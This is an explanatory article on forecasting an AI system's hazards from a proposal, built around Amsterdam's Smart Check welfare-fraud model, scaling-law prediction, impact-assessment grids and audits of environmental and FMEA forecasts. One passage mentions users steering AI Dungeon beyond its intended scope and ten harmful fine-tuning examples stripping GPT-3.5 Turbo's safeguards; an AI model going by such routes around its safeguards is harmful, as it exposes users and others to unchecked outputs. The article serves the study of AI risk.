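# Forecasting an AI project's hazards before any model exists

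## What can be judged before a model exists, and how to score the judgement

Forecasting an AI project's hazards means saying what damage the finished system could do, and to whom, before anyone has trained or prototyped anything. At this stage, people can describe the system's purpose, data, users and setting, and the team can still change almost everything. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) argues that some AI ideas are flawed before anyone writes code, and that repairs to a finished model sometimes make its biases worse. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) observes that regulations, company rules and academic conferences now ask developers for such forecasts.

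In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would score each new welfare application and flag the ones that seemed to need investigating. The project's history comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the test figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. With nothing yet trained, an assessor could have described:

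- the purpose, which was to investigate fewer applicants and to find a real problem in a higher share of those investigated;
- the data, which were records of past investigations to learn from and, for each new applicant, facts about address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits;
- the people affected, meaning everyone who applies for welfare in the city, some of whom would face requests for bank statements, a summons or an unannounced home visit;
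- the staff who act on the output: one enforcement officer checks the flag, a second investigates, and someone in another department decides.

The city described that chain of staff in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. It wrote the entry once a model existed, but nothing in the list above depends on having one.

The assessor could not have known how often the model would be wrong, or about whom. No one could have predicted which odd patterns it would learn from old case files, or how people would adapt to it. Caseworkers might follow its flags without thinking, and applicants might learn which answers keep a score low. The city did foresee that staff could trust the model too much, and planned work instructions and training to prevent this, but no one could tell whether the training worked until staff used the system.

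Knowing the setting still helps a good deal. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that a model's capabilities never determine by themselves whether people come to harm, because harm also depends on who uses the model, for what and under which circumstances. The welfare proposal is favourable in this respect because it involves one task in one office. For general-purpose models, the setting is often unknown. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "open-ended domains" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for environments where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

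Saxena and colleagues ask a team to compare the performance a task requires with the performance it can realistically expect. Speech recognition that makes some mistakes is good enough for a voicemail transcript but not for a court record. Seven small grids break the comparison into questions a team can discuss early, such as how good the data are, which important facts they leave out, how severe an error would be and how easily anyone would notice it. The researchers drew these questions from 774 AI cases, 261 of them cases of harm, and tried the grids on six case studies, a check they call preliminary. This is decent evidence that the questions are relevant, but not that a team with only a proposal would answer them correctly.

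### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Harm is damage that has happened to people, groups, organisations or the environment. Risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. In the welfare case, the hazard is that the model wrongly flags foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones. An honest applicant who falls behind on rent while an investigator goes through her bank statements has suffered a harm. The risk depends on how many such applicants there would be in a year and how badly the delay would hurt them.

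Safety engineers draw the same distinctions but define harm more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, limits harm to injury or damage to health, property or the environment. An unjustified home visit hardly fits that definition, so assessments of AI need the wider one. Keeping hazard and risk separate also matters for scoring, because a forecaster can name the right hazard and be badly wrong about the size of the risk.

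### Writing the forecast down

An impact assessment is a document that a team writes before a project goes ahead, describing whom the project may affect and how. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) defines it to cover benefits and remedies as well as risks. Amsterdam carried out several, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system step by step, list how each step can fail, and score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability. Weidinger and colleagues object that examining parts one at a time does not suit systems in which software and people interact freely. In an alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from unacceptable losses and identify which actions, by people or machines, could lead to them.

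Red-teamers look for weaknesses in a system by trying to misuse it or make it fail. In AI, they often search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so they need a model. Red-team scoping, which means deciding in advance who the testers will be and which misuses and failures they will look for, needs only the proposal. The scope for the welfare model might include testing whether an applicant could lower a score by moving savings around, and the team might include both benefit recipients and fraud investigators. Such a scope is already a forecast, because testers may never look for a failure it leaves out.

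### Scoring

Two numbers do most of the work. Coverage is the share of harms that later occurred which the forecast had named:

coverage = harms that occurred and that the forecast had named ÷ all harms that occurred

A false alarm is a hazard that the forecast named but that did not appear, or appeared on a much smaller scale, for reasons other than prevention. Coverage and the number of false alarms each mean little alone, since a long enough list will cover nearly anything. Chemical engineers faced the coverage problem early. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which they had not investigated, and examined how complete one analysis procedure was during a chemical plant's construction and operation.

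Five outcome codes record what happened with each hazard. In an invented version of the welfare proposal, assessors list 12 hazards, the city runs the system for two years, and a reviewer then sorts the results. For simplicity, each hazard leads to at most one harm.

| Outcome code | Invented example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and contained | A trial run shows that unrelated staff can open applicants' bank data, and the city closes the access | 3 |
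| Foreseen but not acted on | Payments stall while flagged applicants wait, and the city hires no extra investigators | 2 |
| Foreseen but misjudged (underrated) | Caseworkers accept almost every flag unread, which the assessors had thought would be rare | 3 |
| Foreseen but misjudged (false alarm) | Assessors expect applicants to game their scores, and hardly any do | 4 |
| Outside the scope of the assessment | A housing agency borrows the scores, but the assessment covered only the welfare office | 2 |
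| Not imagined | A redesigned application form raises the scores of people who share a flat | 3 |

Ten harms occurred (2 + 3 + 2 + 3) and the forecast included five of them, so coverage is 50%. Four of the 12 warnings were false alarms, or 33%. A rival team might have listed 40 hazards, covered eight of the ten harms and raised 29 false alarms. Whether that is a better forecast depends on how damaging a false alarm is. A city that has to investigate 40 warnings may well take none of them seriously.

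Real cases are harder to code. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, first heard of Smart Check in autumn 2021 and called for an end to it in March 2022, two months before the first reported test results. Building had already begun, so this was somewhat later than the proposal stage. One member has since said that the possibility of discrimination was among the council's reasons. The city tested for bias, found it, tried to correct it, ran a live pilot in 2023 and stopped when bias returned. This could be coded "foreseen and contained", because stopping prevented years of use, or "foreseen but misjudged", because the city had believed its correction worked and people were wrongly flagged in the pilot. The hazard to parents is easier to code because it lay outside the scope of the assessment. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely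 to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the city has said that its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

"Not imagined" is the most convenient code for a developer to claim. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist writing in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, complains that "we can't anticipate everything" tends to become a reason for not looking at all. Before a model exists, developers can follow Hammond's advice to consult incident databases (public collections of reported harms involving AI), vary the assumptions behind their own business plan, and ask prospective users to write scenarios of what could go well or badly.

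### Where the scores mislead

If the assessors had written only that Smart Check "may be biased", they would have told the city very little, because that forecast fits opposite results. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and men more often than women. In the pilot, the bias ran in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. Even for the original model, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, but among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. In a forecasting class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticised pundits on the same grounds, for describing vivid scenarios without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood.

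*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, by Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, says that a forecast can be scored directly only if its event is clear enough for people to agree whether it happened and its probability is a number. It adds that most real forecasts are less clear than this. For example, a forecast that meets both conditions could give a 70% chance that the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged by the first trained model will be at least 25% higher than the share of Dutch applicants. The share was 29% higher in the original model, so this forecast would have come true. The same forecast about the pilot would have failed. One failure does not discredit a 70% forecast, but a scorer with fifty such forecasts can check whether about 35 came true.

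Prevention distorts the score in a different way. In the invented example, suppose the city had also acted on the two hazards it ignored. Eight harms would remain, three of them named, and coverage would fall from 50% to 38%. If the city had prevented all five of the harms it was warned about, coverage would be zero, even though the list of hazards was the same. One way to fix this is to count contained hazards as hits, which gives 8 out of 13, or 62%, however many of the warnings the city acts on. But that assumes the contained hazards were real. If the three hazards contained in the original example would never have appeared anyway, they were false alarms too, and the false-alarm rate rises from 33% to 58%.

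Sometimes there is evidence to settle the matter. Amsterdam measured its model before and after reweighting the training data, which showed what the change did in testing. More often there is no such evidence. The Participation Council's criticism led the city to drop age from the model's inputs, and nobody can say what a version with age would have done unless someone builds it. If the city had taken the council's advice and stopped in March 2022, there would have been no test results at all, and the council's worry would now look like an untested opinion.

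Hindsight also makes missed hazards look like negligence. Rotterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model after Lighthouse Reports exposed its biases, which fell especially on migrant mothers. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified those biases beforehand from the model's categories and the history of Dutch welfare. They may be right, but they knew which categories to examine. The same caution applies to Amsterdam's model, which flagged too many people in its pilot. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. These figures look like an obvious warning, and an assessor could have compared them before training, but Lighthouse Reports drew the connection after the pilot. The only real protection against hindsight is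 a dated document, scored on what it contains and not on what a sympathetic reader can later find in it.

### Is anticipation supposed to predict?

Katzman and colleagues reject scoring anticipation by whether its predictions came true. They define anticipation as combining foresight with action to build a capacity to identify and reduce harm. If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast is wrong in a narrow sense, but the work has succeeded. They would have evaluators ask how the team carried out its foresight exercises, what it documented, whether it acted on what it learned, and what it had prepared in case harm occurred.

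They are right about prevention, as the arithmetic above shows. But readiness for a hazard depends on identifying it first. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), on safety reviews in the process industries, states, "We cannot manage a hazard if we don't know that it exists." NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification Guidance Note* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, also puts identification before management. Katzman and colleagues' own example follows the same order. They imagine a chatbot for American veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor, foresee that officials might cite heavy use of it as grounds for cutting in-person care, and propose a safeguard in case that happens.

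Monitoring, a route for complaints and a willingness to stop can help even against hazards that nobody has named. Amsterdam's monitoring, for example, revealed a bias in the opposite direction to the one the city had corrected. But it covered only the groups that someone had thought to list, which did not include parents. Katzman and colleagues also want policymakers to hold developers liable for skipping best practices for anticipating hazards. Identifying those practices requires counting how often each one finds the hazards that later prove real and how often it misses them.

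## What theory says can and cannot be known from a proposal

A method can forecast a system's hazards only as far as the finished system is predictable. Developers of large language models can predict overall performance before a training run, but they have had much less success predicting particular abilities and harms. Narrower systems such as Amsterdam's welfare model raise a different question, whether the data can support the task, which a team can often partly answer on paper.

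### Predicting a model's loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Loss measures how poor those predictions are. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation used in training (compute). Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. In an early example from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 12%.

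OpenAI used a slightly longer formula for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute, L(C) is the final loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted this curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

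OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which is closer to what a hazard forecaster needs. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But the method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, and the predictions left out the 15 hardest. The method therefore cannot predict abilities that small models lack completely, which are often the ones a safety assessor most wants to know about.

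All these forecasts began from trained models. A team with only a written proposal has no curve to extend unless it borrows one from someone else's models, and making a reliable curve takes a lot of work. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and varied the training settings at each size. They could not see a scaling law with four combinations of settings per size, and got an accurate one only with 256.

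### Why particular abilities and harms are harder

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that a model's loss is predictable, but its specific abilities and the harms that follow from them are not. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day. Loss is an average over a very wide range of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of that text, so the ability can change quickly while the average barely moves. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got it right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

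The researchers also argue that developers may never test for an ability because nobody expects the model to have it, a point that matters more for hazards. To illustrate, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, though they think no one should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

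The racial gap grew smoothly once models passed about 12 billion parameters, and in a separate experiment so did the toxicity of the text that models produced. Anyone who had measured either in a series of smaller models could have extrapolated the trend. These results are therefore better evidence that people fail to consider a hazard than that they cannot predict its growth. A developer of a general-purpose model has little reason to test how it predicts reoffending, and Ganguli and colleagues thought of doing so because COMPAS was already notorious. If such a use had caused harm, the right outcome code would have been "not imagined", even though the trend could have been measured.

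### How smooth progress can produce a sudden hazard

Suppose a harmful task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has the same independent chance of success. The chance of completing the task is then the chance of completing one step raised to the 20th power.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

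If a task requires 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will fail the task about 99 times in 100, and an assessor who tests it may reasonably dismiss the hazard. A successor that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the task more than a third of the time. Small forecasting errors compound in the same way. If the forecast is 95% per step and the true rate is within two percentage points of that, the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

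Real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, but a system can also notice a mistake and repair it. If someone adds a checking tool that repairs half of all failed steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right performs like one that gets 95% right, and its success rate on the whole task triples without further training. Someone with a 12% chance of success per attempt who can try ten times without penalty has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once (again assuming independence). A proposal may mention neither the tool nor the number of attempts.

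Some researchers think that sudden jumps are mostly a product of how performance is measured. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises the 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy show sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The table above shows this pattern, which gives forecasters some help because they can see progress on single steps long before anyone sees a completed task. But if only a completed task does damage, the all-or-nothing measure is still the relevant one for judging the hazard.

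Some jumps also remain under better measurement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, using many random seeds at each size. The seed is the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order of its data. When asked to add numbers longer than any in training, the models at many sizes split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure. The researchers then took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its upper layer 80 times with different seeds and retrained it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. A model three times the size learned the format consistently.

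Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that luck also affects when a model learns an ability. They studied ten versions of each of five model sizes. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten versions learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at widely varying points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it. For an ability like this, a forecaster could give at most a probability before training. Both studies used small or partly reset models because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much, so we can't assume that luck plays as large a part in frontier models.

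### Where prediction stood in late 2026

The two most direct studies of the question seem to contradict each other. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Differences in experimental set-up could also change the pattern. Results on one test of common-sense reasoning rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these problems.

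Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 popular benchmarks directly from compute. For held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the models used for the fit, the average error was about 2 percentage points and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

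Both results can be right. A factor of 6.7 is a small extrapolation compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. The Apple team also fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which makes sense for accuracy but excludes cases where an ability has yet to appear. The 12 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so good predictions on them are little evidence that harm can be predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can improve smoothly on average and still fail catastrophically in rare, safety-critical cases.

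*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews published measurements and finds that as models grow, some safety properties worsen, others improve, and many show flat or mixed trends. The direction of the trend depends on the risk and often on the method, so a developer cannot assume that a larger model will be either safer or more dangerous.

Other researchers get better forecasts by using more information than a proposal contains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by how well each predicted the words of an expert's worked solution. This ranking correlated at 0.81 with the models' real performance, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general text. The method needs the candidate model itself, or at least small trained stand-ins.

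Forecasters miss important outcomes even when they can see the start of training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and the code. The best language models predicted smooth loss curves about as well as specialised curve-fitting methods, or slightly better. But no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail, and a failed training run is a much simpler event than harm to a person.

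*From Data to Behavior* (2026) is the work closest to the proposal stage. It sets the task of predicting a model's unintended behaviour from its training data before training begins, and reports that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot the relevant signals by reading the data. The task also assumes an existing base model, which a team would have if it planned to adapt someone else's model but not if it was starting from scratch.

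A developer with a family of small models can forecast average scores on familiar tests, at least for modest extrapolations. None of these methods can predict from a written proposal a dangerous ability that smaller models do not show at all. A team that plans to build on an existing model is better placed because it can test that model now.

### Users, institutions and the Collingridge dilemma

Even with a perfect forecast of the model, an assessor would not know how people will use it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found ways to make it discuss any topic. An assessor relying on the game's description would have thought about fantasy stories, but players had nearly open access to GPT-3. Users can also alter a model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples were enough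 to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The consequences of a system's errors also depend on how an institution uses it. A wrong flag from a welfare model does an applicant little harm if an officer dismisses it the same afternoon, but serious harm if her payments stop for a month. The proposal can describe the intended procedure, but staffing may change the next year and other agencies may start using the system. Saxena and colleagues mention CLEAR, which Thomson Reuters developed to detect fraud for shops and banks, and which law enforcement later used for its own purposes. The original customers' plans would not have revealed the risk to people under police investigation.

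David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are obvious, other things have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem and recommended choices that remain easy to reverse.

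Amsterdam's Smart Check project shows both the dilemma and a partial way around it. In 2019 the city could have dropped the project at almost no cost, but it had no results to judge it by. By 2023 it had paid for a model, a bias correction and a pilot, and it could still stop because the welfare office did not yet depend on the system. The pilot gave the city evidence while the decision was still reversible, but it wrongly flagged some applicants. Testing a system in use and then deciding whether to stop works less well for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, since it cannot recall the copies.

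The dilemma is easy to overstate because even at the start, when people know least about a technology, they may know enough to reject a particular use of it.

### Ideas that fail on paper

Ganguli and colleagues worry that a general-purpose model can be hazardous because it turns out to do more than anyone expected, whereas the systems that Saxena and colleagues discuss caused harm because they did less than their task required. Hazards of the second kind are easier to forecast, because the assessor does not have to list everything a model might do and can instead show that the available data cannot support the accuracy the task demands.

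Their most persuasive example compares two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Both use public administrative records to estimate the chance that a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment, so an error could contribute to breaking up a family or leaving a child in danger. Hello Baby identifies parents of newborns who might want support, which they can refuse. If it picks the wrong family, that family receives an offer it does not need. Both systems' records are patchy, but only the screening tool has to be excellent. An assessor could see that difference in a one-page description of each project.

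The seven grids make such comparisons systematic. A team rates its idea on two three-point scales in each grid, and red cells mark the worst combinations.

| Grid | One scale | The other scale |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Performance the team can expect | Minimum needed to be useful and avoid harm |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups of people | Importance of avoiding a gap |
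| Cost of errors | Performance the team can expect | Severity of an error's consequences |
| Data quality | Actual quality of the data | How well the task tolerates poor data |
| Model unobservables | Importance of facts missing from the data | Effect of their absence on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors | How far users or the task can tolerate them |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easily people notice errors | Effort needed to put them right |

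The main judgement is based on the grids for required performance, disparate performance and cost of errors. The other four grids help a team place its idea on those three.

To assess required performance for the Amsterdam proposal as it stood in 2019, the team would first estimate how well the model was likely to do. Its training data were records of past investigations, so they covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate. Saxena and colleagues add that civil servants who judge benefit claims consider things that records often omit, such as a change in someone's circumstances or efforts to find work. "Moderate" would have been a sensible estimate.

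The minimum is harder to set. Staff would review each Smart Check flag and decide whether to refuse benefits, which lowers the requirement. Saxena and colleagues contrast this kind of arrangement with Fraud Detect, an American product that automatically denies or suspends benefit applications it scores as fraudulent, and which they think would have to be excellent. But a wrong flag in Amsterdam could bring an unannounced home visit, and the model had to do better than caseworkers already did to meet the city's aims. A city official could defend "moderate" as the minimum and approve the idea, while a member of the Participation Council could defend "excellent" and place it in the red.

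The first test suggests that "moderate" would have been about right for expected performance, since the model was wrong about at least a third of the people it flagged. So before anyone had paid for development, the city could have used the grid to get a fair idea of the model's quality and to uncover a disagreement about what quality was acceptable, though not to settle it. The city could not have used the disparate-performance grid to predict which groups the model would treat worse, and those groups changed between the first test and the pilot.

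### How well tested are the grids?

The reasoning behind the grids is sound within its limits, because a model cannot recover facts that its data neither contain nor imply. But there is little evidence on whether teams can use the grids to tell bad ideas from good ones.

The researchers derived the risk factors from 774 cases whose outcomes they knew. Of these, 261 were cases of harm, taken from two incident databases and earlier research. The other 513 were 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. Unsurprisingly, factors drawn from past failures fit those failures. A city would want to know how many of the 513 also land in red cells, because that would indicate the rate of false alarms, but the study does not report this number.

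Saxena and colleagues also excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft, and say the grids are not meant to capture unintended privacy violations. This was a reasonable way to limit the study, but in the welfare proposal it would leave out applicants who manipulate their scores and staff who look up bank data without a legitimate reason. For a general-purpose model, misuse may be the larger part of the problem. The seven grids test whether a system is likely to be good enough for its intended job, so a proposal that passes them all still needs a separate assessment of how people could deliberately misuse the system.

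The six case studies form three pairs, each comparing a troubled system with a more successful one from a similar field. The researchers already knew which was which when they placed the systems on the grids. They also had plenty of room for judgement, because terms such as "moderate" and "severe" deliberately have no fixed thresholds, so that teams can adapt them to their own setting. For Fraud Detect, they also argue that people could have anticipated harm because a similar system in the Netherlands had already failed. That failure is a good reason for caution, but an assessor who knew about it would not have needed a grid to see that.

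A blind trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could collect project descriptions written before development began, remove the names and any hint of the outcome, and ask several teams to place each project independently. They could then compare the red cells with what happened and check whether the teams agreed. The sample would need many projects that went well, to expose a team that caught all the failures only by marking every public-sector model red.

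## What older fields found when they checked their predictions

Environmental planners and hospital safety teams have been forecasting harm for decades, and researchers have checked some of their forecasts. The planners worked from proposals, as an AI assessor would have to. The hospital teams had an easier job, because most of them analysed treatments their own staff already gave.

### Environmental impact statements

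Since 1969, American law has required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or permit a project that could seriously affect the environment. The statement describes the project's likely effects. An audit published in 1987 compared 239 forecasts from 29 of these statements with what happened. Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. Still, fairly few forecasts were wrong, and even fewer impacts came as a complete surprise.

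Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, did the same for 28 UK projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check 488 of 865 predictions and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of those they could check but only 44% of the total. They could not check the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on timing. The overall share that were accurate or nearly accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

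Across all 28 projects, Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that no one had predicted, which is an excellent record for coverage. EIANZ, a professional body for impact assessors in Australia and New Zealand, similarly reports that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often over- or underestimate it. It adds that their reports tend to play down uncertainty, perhaps because the writers want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

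More recent audits have tested narrower predictions, with mostly worse results. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, found that three coal mines in British Columbia delivered 59% of the jobs and 34% of the tax revenue forecast. These forecasts covered benefits rather than hazards, but the mines are in endangered caribou habitat, and overstating the benefits makes the same damage look more acceptable.

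In *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, Lintott, Richardson and colleagues ranked 29 wind farms by the risk to bats that surveyors had perceived before construction, and again by the number of bats the turbines later killed. The two rankings correlated at only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Part of the reason may be that turbines change how bats behave, which surveyors cannot observe before the turbines are built. At 23 British wind farms, common pipistrelles were 37% more active near turbines than at matched locations without one.

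Auditors also checked predictions for the early years of construction at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset, and counted a figure as accurate if it fell within 10% of the prediction. The forecasts for jobs and traffic were mostly accurate. The housing forecasts were less accurate because incoming workers rented privately, and concentrated in the town of Bridgwater, much more than the developer had expected. The auditors found no public data for most of the effects on wildlife and environmental health. More than 90% of workers used the park-and-ride scheme, but some unexpectedly left their cars in nearby villages, which annoyed residents.

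### Failed safeguards and changed plans

Some forecasts fail because the assessor identifies the hazard but trusts the remedy too much. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, reviewed impact statements and similar documents for 71 American metal mines and studied 25 of the mines in detail. They distinguish the documents' forecasts of "potential" water quality, which ignore protective measures and are close to the worst case, from forecasts of "predicted" water quality, which assume that those measures work.

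According to Earthworks, which supported the study's publication, all 25 mines were predicted to meet water-quality standards. Of these, 19 (76%) later broke the standards, and protective measures failed at 64%. Earthworks campaigns against damage from mining, and the researchers chose the 25 partly because their data were easy to obtain, so the true failure rate for all mines could be lower. But even if the other 46 mines all met the standards, more than a quarter of the 71 would have failed.

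Kuipers and colleagues identify failed protective measures as the most common cause of damage. Errors in describing the rock and groundwater were another important cause. Under the outcome codes, most of these cases would be "foreseen but misjudged". Amsterdam made a similar mistake with its bias correction. If a proposal records each hazard with and without its planned safeguards, as the mining statements did, a reviewer can at least see how much depends on the safeguards.

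Other forecasts fail because the developer builds something different from what it planned. *Offshore Wind Farm Cumulative Effects Assessments* compares the plans for 12 offshore wind farms with what developers built, focusing on pile driving, which can disturb marine mammals. Developers began installing foundations an average of 6.5 years after submitting their assessments, and turbine technology had often advanced by then. They installed 49% of the turbines and drove 12% of the piles they had assessed.

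The assessments therefore tended to overstate the disturbance, and many of their warnings would count as false alarms. But the rules required assessors to assume the worst case across a broad range of designs, and they may have been right about the wind farm they assessed. An AI team that swaps its model or data halfway through a project makes the forecast hard to score for the same reason.

### How FMEA works

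Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) reached hospitals in the early 1990s, after wide use in the aerospace and car industries. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out its five steps. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, followed much the same procedure for lung radiotherapy at a UK cancer centre:

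1. The organisation chooses a process, usually a risky one. The centre treats about 350 lung cancer patients a year with intensive radiotherapy.
2. It assembles a team from several professions. This one had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers.
3. The team draws a chart of the process and lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects. The centre's chart had 20 steps, and the team settled on 36 possible failures.
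4. The team scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores. A failure that is hard to notice gets a high detectability score.
5. The team recommends changes to reduce the risks, starting with the failures that seem most pressing.

The product in step 4 is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × detectability

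At the cancer centre, calling the wrong patient in for treatment scored 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for detectability. Multiplying these gives a priority number of 40, which placed it 31st of the 36 failures. Positioning a patient up to 5 millimetres out scored 4, 9 and 7, which gives 252, and came fourth. It is reasonable for a rare failure to lose some priority to a common one, but multiplying the scores is not a sound way to decide how much.

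### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the steps between scores need not be equal. On the likelihood scale that Shebl and colleagues describe, 5 means once every six months, 8 means once a month, and 9 means once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 multiplies the frequency by six, while going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about eight or nine.

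Their worked example takes two failures with the same priority number and raises the severity of each by one point:

| | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Failure A, one point more severe | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Failure B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Failure B, one point more severe | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

The same one-point change adds 64 to A and 24 to B. So A now ranks above B, even though B is near the top of the severity scale and A is in the lower half.

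The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose a team replaces the severity scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on with 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling each time. The failures stay in the same order of severity, but a score of 4 becomes 8 and a score of 9 becomes 256. A now scores 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 and B scores 256 × 3 × 8 = 6,144, which puts B far ahead without any new information about either failure.

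Very different failures can also get the same priority number. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, and 24 different combinations of ratings produce 60.

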